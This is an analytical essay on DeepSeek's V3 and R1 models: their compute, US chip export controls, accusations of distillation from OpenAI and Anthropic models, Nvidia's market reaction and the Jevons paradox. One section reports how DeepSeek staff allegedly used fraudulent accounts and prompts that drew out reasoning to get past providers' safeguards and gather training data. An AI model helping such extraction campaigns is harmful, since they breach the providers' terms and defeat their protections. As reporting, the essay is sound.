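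The committee also noted that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen as China's fell, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue. But a customer can pay through a Singapore office and take delivery almost anywhere, so the gap is a reason to investigate but is weak evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

Neither the fraud charges nor the American inquiry amounts to a finding that DeepSeek held barred chips, and later official action did not produce one. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American exporters may supply only with a licence, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests that investigators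 could learn more from a company's power consumption, materials and staffing than from expensive attempts to reverse-engineer its models.

### Why efficiency research takes computing

The chips that DeepSeek did not use in the final run matter because, as Heim and Huang argued, it needed computing to find its methods. Many ideas turn out to be useless, and an ablation experiment on a bad idea takes as many chip hours as one on a good idea. If a developer needs n improvements, each test uses c FLOP, and a fraction p of the ideas succeed, then on average

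research compute = n × c / p

DeepSeek's published tests of three features in V3 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 × 10^23 for each. If every idea had worked, these would have been the only tests needed. If only one idea in five had worked, finding three would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as V3's pre-training. The one-in-five rate is only an illustration. A laboratory can save compute by dropping bad ideas after a small test, but it can't rely on small tests alone because some methods behave differently in larger models.

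DeepSeek has not published how much compute its research used. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee mentions "hundreds of experiments" before the final run. Patel and colleagues write that developing the compressed attention memory alone took a team several months and a lot of GPU time.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes, also takes computing, but R1's seems to have taken little. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had expected it to take a lot. The first version of the R1 paper gave no figure for compute, and they claimed that DeepSeek had left it out because it would reveal more chips than the company's account suggested. V3's 2,048 chips could have supplied the GPU hours that DeepSeek later published for R1 in three days, and creating the data took only a small share of those hours. The published total leaves out earlier experiments, so it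 doesn't refute the estimate of 50,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis was wrong that the missing figure hid extra chips.

DeepSeek had far more computing to work with than V3's final run used, even if SemiAnalysis overestimated its stock of chips. If it bought the 2,048 H800s legally, it must have ordered them before the ban of October 2023, about a year before it trained V3. In a year, those chips could provide 17.9 million GPU hours, more than six times the total for V3. High-Flyer's A100s would have added to that. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, V3's run used about 3 percent of their annual capacity. The company also used its chips to train other models and serve users, so not all of this time was available for experiments.

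### Whether scarcity caused the innovations

The export rules left DeepSeek with slower connections between its chips and probably fewer chips than it wanted. Brookings and others attributed V3's efficiency to this scarcity.

There is strong evidence that slow connections affected how V3 was built. According to SemiAnalysis, an H800 computes as fast as an H100 but has slower networking, and much of V3's engineering deals with that difference. But that work only brought DeepSeek's H800s roughly level with Meta's H100s. V3's saving over Llama came from needing fewer operations, which slow connections don't explain.

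Companies with plenty of chips developed methods similar to DeepSeek's, so a chip shortage may not explain its efficient design, even though a company with fewer chips has more to gain from needing fewer operations. Google had used a mixture of experts in language models by 2020. Patel and colleagues say that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit arithmetic for some time before V3. They add that Google, which had far more computing than DeepSeek, released a reasoning model called Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1. It was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the only three tests for which Google published results. Large companies also gain from efficiency because they pay for the computing used to produce every answer.

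The compressed attention memory is probably the best candidate for an invention prompted by a shortage of chips. It was DeepSeek's own idea, and Patel and colleagues report that it caught the attention of many leading American laboratories. It lets one chip serve more users, which is very useful to a company that can't buy more chips. The shortage may have motivated DeepSeek to develop it, but the work still took months of experiments, which the company could run because of the chips it already had.

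It's also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek's researchers felt. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use in some of its job advertisements. But companies exaggerate in job advertisements, and DeepSeek's founder had complained that the embargo on advanced chips was his main problem. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, but he relied on the 50,000 figure without allowing for the weakness of the H20.

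The same export rules applied to every laboratory in China, so they can't explain why DeepSeek did better than most of the others. Patel and colleagues mention other causes. High-Flyer funded the work with its own money, which let DeepSeek act on ideas quickly. DeepSeek hired for ability and curiosity over credentials. Because it ran its own data centres, its engineers could change everything from the model's design to the way the chips exchanged data.

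According to the University of Virginia analysis, controls of this kind can push a rival to innovate in directions that erode the American advantage. V3 supports the idea that controls can influence the direction of innovation, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that they made DeepSeek more efficient overall, since Google and other companies with ample computing developed similar methods.

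### How distillation works

DeepSeek may also have benefited from computing that it never owned. In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a strong model, called the teacher, to train another, called the student. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for recognising images and speech. In that version, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. If p_T is the teacher's probability for an answer and p_S is the student's, training reduces

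loss = −Σ p_T × log p_S

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. If the teacher is 70 percent sure that a picture shows a wolf and 25 percent sure that it shows a dog, the student learns the right answer and also that the two animals look alike.

A customer of a commercial language model usually sees only the text it produces, so a rival company uses a simpler method. It sends many questions to the commercial model (the teacher), keeps the good answers, and trains its own model (the student) on them as it would on answers written by people. It can also have the teacher grade the student's output and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

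Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its Flash models from larger ones to give customers a faster and cheaper product (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says that distillation by outside researchers is also widely accepted, provided they aren't building a competing product. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to build one.

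DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers from R1. These models learned to reason step by step without any reinforcement learning of their own. Because DeepSeek published R1's parameters, other developers could also train models on R1's answers.

Distillation supplies training data for one part of a longer process, and the developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers. It doesn't produce a copy of the teacher model. As Toner explains, a thief who wants the whole model has to steal the file that contains its parameters.

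### The accusations of 2025

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of using its models to train R1 in late January 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally* relays a Financial Times report in which OpenAI said it had evidence of this, but OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Outsiders could see that V3 sometimes identified itself as an OpenAI model, but training on the many ChatGPT-written texts on the web could also cause this. The University of Virginia analysis also concluded that distillation was likely, based on DeepSeek's incentives and how easy the methods were to use.

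In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and that they used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels. It based these findings on meetings with American companies and on documents that it did not release, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

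Outsiders can examine one part of the accusation, OpenAI's claim that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. But o1 hid its full reasoning from users, so outsiders had little to compare with R1's. Similar phrasing could also have come from text on the web.

During *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper, which was published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data included OpenAI text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s news team that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's examples.

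Those reproductions and R1-Zero, which learned from problems with checkable answers, are the best evidence on DeepSeek's side. They show that reinforcement learning could have produced R1's reasoning without a teacher model, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek used one. DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples also doesn't cover the charge that it used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering.

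### The accusations of 2026

In a new memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a Bloomberg account carried by Deccan Chronicle, says that DeepSeek's methods were becoming more sophisticated and that it was using them to train R1's successor. The memo therefore added little about how DeepSeek had built R1.

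Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei had taken DeepSeek at its word and expressed no position on distillation.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
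|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic, and that details attached to the requests identified specific researchers at the company. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers against criteria, or to replace politically sensitive questions with ones Chinese censors would accept.

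Anthropic's accusation is much more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, has long supported tighter chip controls, and did not release the underlying records. It also gave no dates for the campaigns, so readers can't match them to particular DeepSeek models.

DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. It had used ten times as many examples to turn V3 into an assistant, and R1-Zero's training scored about 5.3 million answers. Even if all of DeepSeek's exchanges went into one model, they could have provided only a modest part of its training after the base model. But a small number of examples can still matter. DeepSeek began R1's own training with a few thousand carefully chosen examples of reasoning, so the number of exchanges isn't enough to judge how much they helped.

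The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He told agencies to share intelligence with American developers and consider ways to hold the foreign companies responsible. The Next Web noted that no sanctions came with the memo. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

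Officials had to avoid condemning a method that American companies also use. In July, when the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he objected to large, covert campaigns to take proprietary technology. By this distinction, the offence is using false accounts and breaking the terms of service, and Toner calls such a breach a contractual violation.

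American officials and experts disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing it, but that public information did not show how much it contributed. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up with American companies. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek among several companies in a joint advisory. They called distillation "not a supplement" to these companies' development but "the critical core of it", and based this conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that the advisory added evidence for the accusations.

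But scale shows only how much a company wanted the data. Measuring the data's importance would require comparing models trained with and without it. The only published count for DeepSeek is Anthropic's, and it is the smallest of the three.

China rejected the advisory. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American and other developers use everywhere, and accused Washington of a double standard. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times said in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory gave no evidence. The ministry's defence of distillation in general does not answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

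On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department cited the risk of sensitive data reaching China, so the order does not resolve the questions about distillation or smuggled chips. The same day, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding over alleged theft of AI trade secrets. A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January, though a court partly overturned the verdict in August. His case concerned documents taken from Google and did not involve DeepSeek.

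### What distillation would mean for DeepSeek's cost

The published GPU hours could be right even if DeepSeek distilled V3 and R1 from another developer's models, as it has been accused of doing. Pre-training took 96 percent of V3's hours, and DeepSeek had to do that work on its own chips whatever text it used. Better training examples from a teacher model would have produced a better model in the same number of hours. Distillation would therefore help explain why V3 and R1 performed so well for their cost, and some of the apparent algorithmic progress would be due to another developer's training run.

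A follower can buy this benefit very cheaply. If DeepSeek had bought all 800,000 examples for R1's last round of supervised fine-tuning from o1, at 3,000 tokens each, it would have paid $144,000 at OpenAI's list price of $60 per million tokens. OpenAI had to build o1 before it could sell any answers, and it recovers that cost from all its customers together. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek made such a purchase, but a follower that did would have very little of the leader's spending in its own accounts.

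If a larger training run elsewhere supplied part of DeepSeek's data, DeepSeek's low cost would be the cost of catching up to a leader, and it would probably rise if the leader stopped selling access. That would weaken the claim that DeepSeek had made large amounts of compute unnecessary.

Distillation also exposes a gap in export controls, which keep chips out of China but don't stop a Chinese developer from using the output of chips in America. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it found resellers offering it there, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic nevertheless argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because extracting and using the data at scale also takes advanced chips. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* similarly urged the White House to address the link between distillation and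 chip access. That link was weak for R1, whose final training took so few GPU hours that a much smaller laboratory could have supplied them once it had a good base model.

American companies can limit distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, but Toner warns that stricter detection will also catch legitimate customers. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which is Anthropic's clearest evidence that a follower depends on the leader.

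## Whether cheaper training means fewer chips

In January 2025 many investors bet that greater efficiency would reduce demand for chips. On Monday 27 January they drove Nvidia's shares down 16.9 percent, from $142.62 to $118.51 (Athrappully, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*). The company lost about $593 billion of market value, which NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, called the biggest drop ever for an American company.

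Shares in other companies that supplied the AI boom fell too. Fortune reported that TSMC's American shares lost more than 15 percent and ASML's lost nearly 8 percent. Shares in Broadcom, another chip designer, lost between 17 and 19 percent, depending on the report. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which rely on Nvidia's chips for their data-centre businesses, each fell by at least 8.7 percent.

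### What investors feared

Forecasts of Nvidia's sales assumed that leading models would keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. If a developer could train and run such a model for a small fraction of the expected cost, those forecasts were too high, and so were cloud companies' plans to buy chips. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described a fear that spending on chips had peaked, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*.

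Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, tests this explanation in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He compares financial markets' reaction to R1 with their reaction to Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
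| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after Kimi K3's release as they had in January 2025, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 chipmakers' shares fell most, while those of Amazon and Meta, which buy huge quantities of chips, rose slightly. Kimi K3 came with no comparable claim of cheap training and cost nearly as much to use as some leading American models. Its release hurt rival Chinese developers most. If investors had mainly feared a new Chinese competitor in January 2025, Meta's shares should have done worse.

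This pattern fits a fear that demand for chips would drop, but Taboga doesn't claim to have measured how much of either fall the models caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies in general and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month before the sell-off. But V3 matched only general-purpose models, while R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model and was far cheaper to use. Taboga says prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on R1's adoption had circulated. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention on 27 January, a week after specialists noticed R1. But it bases that date on app rankings, press coverage and the market fall itself, so it can't show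 whether public attention caused the selling.

### The recovery and the later fall

Nvidia's shares began to recover the next day and had passed their old price by the end of June 2025. That date is inferred from The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, which described a low of about $149 during trading on 12 November 2026 as the shares' lowest price since June 2025. They had reached a record close of about $240 on 6 October 2026, a figure implied by finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

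Later in November the shares traded at $124.51, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA Aktie News* (2026). That was below their price before the DeepSeek sell-off, although Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than tripled in the meantime. Investors had two reasons to sell: Huang's resignation on 12 November, which the board reversed eleven days later, and growing doubts about AI spending. A share price reflects expected profits and confidence in a company's managers, so it is a poor measure of how many chips people are buying.

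### The Jevons reply

Many people who thought the sell-off was a mistake used a 19th-century argument. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

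Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox on social media around the time of the sell-off and predicted that AI use would soar as it became more efficient and accessible. Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, so he had an interest in being right. The Cantor analysts also expected demand for computing to rise and advised clients to buy Nvidia shares.

Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers chip use depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose a new method gets g times as much AI work out of each chip, and the price of that work falls by the same factor. The elasticity of demand, e, measures the response. If it is constant, buyers want g^e times as much work. Each unit of work now needs only 1/g as much chip time, so total chip use changes by a factor of

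g^e / g = g^(e−1)

With a tenfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want about 32 times as much work, and chip use rises by a factor of about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, they want only about 3.2 times as much work, and chip use falls to about a third of its earlier level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, chip use doesn't change, so the paradox requires an elasticity above 1.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the same condition for total spending on computing. It separates two effects of lower prices. They bring in more customers and uses, and they encourage developers to build services that use more computing for each task. According to the paper, the second effect matters more in AI.

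The formula also assumes that chips account for the whole price. If chips are half of what a customer pays, and staff, software and support are the rest, a tenfold saving on chips cuts the price only from 100 to 55. With an elasticity of 1.5, the customer then buys about 2.5 times as much work but needs a quarter as many chips, so the paradox fails even though demand is elastic. Chips are a smaller share of the total price for a bank rebuilding its customer service around AI than for a programmer buying tokens directly from a developer.

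Cheaper training doesn't reduce the cost of answering each question, because a developer pays for a training run once. R1's low price depended largely on V3's cheap inference. For training, the relevant elasticity is how much more computing developers want when each unit achieves more. A developer that keeps its budget fixed and trains a better model has an elasticity of 1. Amodei predicted that companies would raise their budgets as training became more efficient, which implies an elasticity above 1, but he gave no estimate.

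### How strongly buyers respond to lower prices

Research on energy usually finds that efficiency raises use by less than Jevons described. *Carbon Connect* (2024), a paper on the environmental cost of computing, cites earlier work in which increased use cancelled 10 to 40 percent of the savings from better technology, so consumption still fell.

Computing may be different because people keep finding new uses for it. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, found no direct estimate of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the calculation in AI, so it used studies of cloud computing instead. The last column below applies the formula to those studies' results.

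| What the study measured | Elasticity | Chip use after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early demand for Amazon's cloud servers, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times as much |
| Several groups of rented cloud servers | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.43 to 0.87 times as much |
| Cloud servers at fixed and fluctuating prices | About 0.5 | 0.32 times as much |

Only the oldest estimate supports the paradox, and it comes from a time when cloud computing was new and many businesses had not tried it yet. AI may now be at a similar stage. If so, demand could become less elastic as the market matures.

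For language models, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). At that value, greater efficiency would leave chip use almost unchanged. The estimate relates use of each provider's open models to that provider's price. When a provider cuts its price, some of the extra use probably comes from customers switching from rivals, which doesn't increase total demand. But a short-run estimate misses applications that take developers months to build.

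*State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and concluded that overall demand was inelastic. Businesses with important tasks paid high prices for models they trusted. The study found some signs of the paradox among cheap, fast models, as users put them into more products and gave them longer texts to work on. Some customers keep the savings. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

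*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that the limits will loosen because reasoning models can use almost unlimited computing. A model can always explore more solutions or recheck its work, and according to the paper, there is no natural point at which this stops being useful. But somebody has to pay for each extra step. A mathematician might pay for a thousand attempts at a proof, but a person asking for a recipe would not pay for a second attempt. Even if performance keeps improving with more computing, demand stops growing when the improvement is worth less than it costs.

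### Spending and chip sales since R1

The largest cloud companies did not cut their spending after January 2025. By the end of October that year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had raised their combined spending plans for 2025 to more than $380 billion, according to CNBC figures in Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* (2025). A year later, The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) put their plans for 2026 at about $750 billion. The company figures for 2026 below come from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

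| Company | Plan for 2025, in billions | Plan for 2026, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $125 | About $220 |
| Alphabet | $91–93 | About $200 |
| Microsoft | $94 or more (fiscal year ending June 2026) | $175 |
| Meta | $70–72 | About $150 |

These totals also include buildings, power equipment and other investments, and some of the increase comes from higher prices. Meta attributed part of the April 2026 increase in its planned spending to component costs, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

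Nvidia's sales are closer to a measure of chip demand. Its revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, the last full quarter before V3 came out. Revenue rose to $57.0 billion a year later (NVIDIA, 2025) and to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue, up 71 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Smaller AI cloud providers, manufacturers and other businesses accounted for another $47.5 billion, up 195 percent. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to finanzen.at's *Buy Nvidia Now, Before Jensen Huang Testifies* (2026).

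The amount of AI work rose much faster than revenue on at least one marketplace. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter's customers used 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as many. Use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew nearly 40-fold, even as their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. Taboga calls the increase in chip sales and token use "Jevons paradox in practice". But OpenRouter attracts customers who compare models and prices, and some of its growth must have come from people who previously bought elsewhere, so the whole market probably grew more slowly.

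A company with a strong model still needs chips to run it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, whose parameters it published, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve every customer.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer frontier models

Token prices have fallen a great deal, though mostly for models below the frontier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a 600-fold decline between 2020 and 2026. Prices in its cheapest group halved about every 1.1 years, and those in the middle group about every 1.55 years. It attributes the decline almost entirely to better software and model design. The most advanced models did not follow the trend, because developers charged an average of 31.5 times as much for reasoning. The paper dates the start of stronger price competition to May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, so R1 did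 not start it.

In *The Price of Progress*, published in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell quickly, while running the best models through the same kinds of tests became more expensive.

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, nearly seven times R1's price at release. The model also used about 130 million output tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running those tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $5,631 with Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, and $712 with GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese model. If newer models write more before they answer, the cost per task can rise even as the price per token falls.

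### Other reasons for the growth

Rising chip sales show that efficiency gains did not cause a collapse in demand. They don't show that the gains caused the rise, because demand might have grown anyway. If D is the factor by which demand would have grown at unchanged prices, chip use changes by

D × g^(e−1)

Nvidia's revenue grew 3.3-fold in the two years to October 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue tracks chip use and that efficiency improved tenfold over the same period. Two explanations would then fit the sales figures equally well. If the elasticity is 1.5, greater efficiency explains almost all the growth, and demand grew only 4% for other reasons (D = 1.04). If the elasticity is 0.5, greater efficiency alone would have cut chip use by two thirds, but demand grew about 10.4-fold for other reasons.

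A company may also buy more chips because it fears losing the market to a rival with a better model. Zuckerberg told analysts in April 2026 that Meta had no "very precise plan" for developing each of its AI products, yet he raised spending. An analyst at the research firm Forrester attributed such decisions to how large the rewards for leading in AI appear to be. This resembles the performance effect, in which companies use greater efficiency to build stronger models, but rivalry can raise budgets even when efficiency doesn't improve.

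Reasoning models also increased computing per answer. It's hard to say how much of this increase to attribute to the Jevons paradox. Cheap tokens make long reasoning affordable for more tasks, so *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* includes such changes in its elasticity. But OpenAI introduced o1 before R1 made long reasoning cheap. Customers wanted longer reasoning because it gave better answers, so some of the growth in inference would have happened without DeepSeek's low prices.

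Investor enthusiasm also raised spending by making it easier to finance. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Companies make such commitments because they expect demand, but they may be wrong.

A better test would compare similar customers whose AI prices fell by different amounts, and measure how much computing they used before and after. It would also have to follow them long enough to include new products. National or industry totals can't separate the effects of prices, model quality and enthusiasm, because all three changed together.

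### Whether returns can support the spending

The case for continued spending is based on sales that cloud companies have already made. Microsoft's Azure sales grew 48 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $33.2 billion for the quarter. Google's cloud sales more than doubled, and its cloud operating income more than tripled. In April, Google reported more than $460 billion of contracted cloud work that it had yet to deliver.

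Yet many investors think spending has grown faster than the returns justify. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value on 29 October 2026, after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its plan to spend as much as $205 billion that year. Google's popular AI features had made its search business less profitable. Bank of America estimated that the largest cloud companies could spend $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses would bring in.

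Model developers also have to earn enough to pay for their computing. NDTV Profit's *Double Whammy?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 percent below its internal target. Axios had put its recurring revenue near $70 billion in September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and may have used different measures, so the size of any shortfall is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) linked the Nasdaq's 2.36 percent fall on 4 December to doubts about OpenAI's revenue and to a report that Nvidia would delay a financial filing.

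Greater efficiency could make the problem worse if demand is inelastic. When the price of AI work falls by a factor of g, sellers' revenue is multiplied by g^(e−1), as chip use is in the simple model. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price cut would leave sellers with about a third of their earlier revenue. They could make up the loss by charging more for better models, as the leading developers have tried to do, but only while customers find the difference worth paying for.

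Spending on chips could fall even if companies still find AI useful, because lenders might refuse to finance losses or cloud companies might decide that they had built enough data centres for several years. A drop in chip purchases would not by itself show that DeepSeek's methods had made large clusters unnecessary, because companies could keep running the chips they already owned at full capacity.

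## Whether the export controls failed

R1 came out in January 2025, only fifteen months after the United States barred exports of the H800 chip to China. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on that chip, which the October 2022 rule had allowed. The two models therefore show what a skilled laboratory could do under that rule, but they are weak evidence about the stricter rule that followed.

The first rule left a large gap. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China at more than $9 billion in the year before the rule changed, though that figure includes chips with other uses. It also cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period, because the A800 and H800 were nearly as good as the A100 and H100.

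RAND argued that if the Commerce Department had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at calculation than the H100. At that speed, pre-training V3 on 2,048 chips would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. But with about 13,700 H20s, DeepSeek could have kept to the original schedule, and SemiAnalysis thinks it ended up with more than twice that many. A better rule would have made V3 slower or more expensive to build, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

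### The argument that controls need time

Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite". A ban on sales doesn't affect the chips a country already has, and Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips. American companies were building centres for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand what they had, especially if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train.

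A simple calculation shows why the effect would start small. Suppose American computing capacity grows by a factor of a each year and Chinese capacity by a factor of b. Then

ratio after t years = ratio at the start × (a / b)^t

If American computing capacity triples each year and the controls hold Chinese growth to a doubling, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity rises only 1.7-fold in the fifteen months from the H800 ban to R1, and 3.4-fold in three years. These growth rates are illustrative, but any steady difference between them compounds in the same way.

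DeepSeek's models are consistent with Heim and Huang's other point, that export controls affect a whole industry more than they affect a single training run. A determined company can get the 2,048 chips that trained V3, or the 512 that trained R1, under almost any rule, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes far more chips.

The best evidence for defenders of the controls came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the embargo, not money, held the company back and estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing to get the same results. Both statements come from an interview that ChinaTalk translated in November 2024, a month before V3 came out. The fourfold estimate therefore predates DeepSeek's best-known improvements and was probably out of date for DeepSeek itself by the time people quoted it. His complaint about the embargo is harder to dismiss.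 Executives like to blame outside obstacles, but Liang would have had little reason to complain about the embargo if he thought scarcity had helped him.

The delay argument fits any result, because its supporters can read a weak Chinese model as a sign that the controls are working and a strong one as a sign that they haven't had time to work. Heim and Huang set no date by which the effect should appear, but their reasoning implies some tests. By the end of 2026 the ban on the H800 was more than three years old, and the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 were well out of date. If the controls mattered, Chinese developers should by then have been scaling up their training more slowly than American ones and turning customers away for lack of chips. It would count against the controls if a Chinese laboratory repeatedly matched the best American models on the day of their release, or if Chinese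 chipmakers filled the shortage sooner than they would have without the ban.

These tests would be easier to apply if the policy had stayed the same.

### American policy after R1

Officials cited DeepSeek mainly as a reason to tighten controls. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators in late January 2025 that DeepSeek had got around the rules to obtain Nvidia's chips and that this had to end. The House Select Committee on China made a similar argument in its report that April.

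Heim and Huang, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation had all asked for a restriction on the H20, which runs models much better than it trains them. When the administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, it gave another reason, the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

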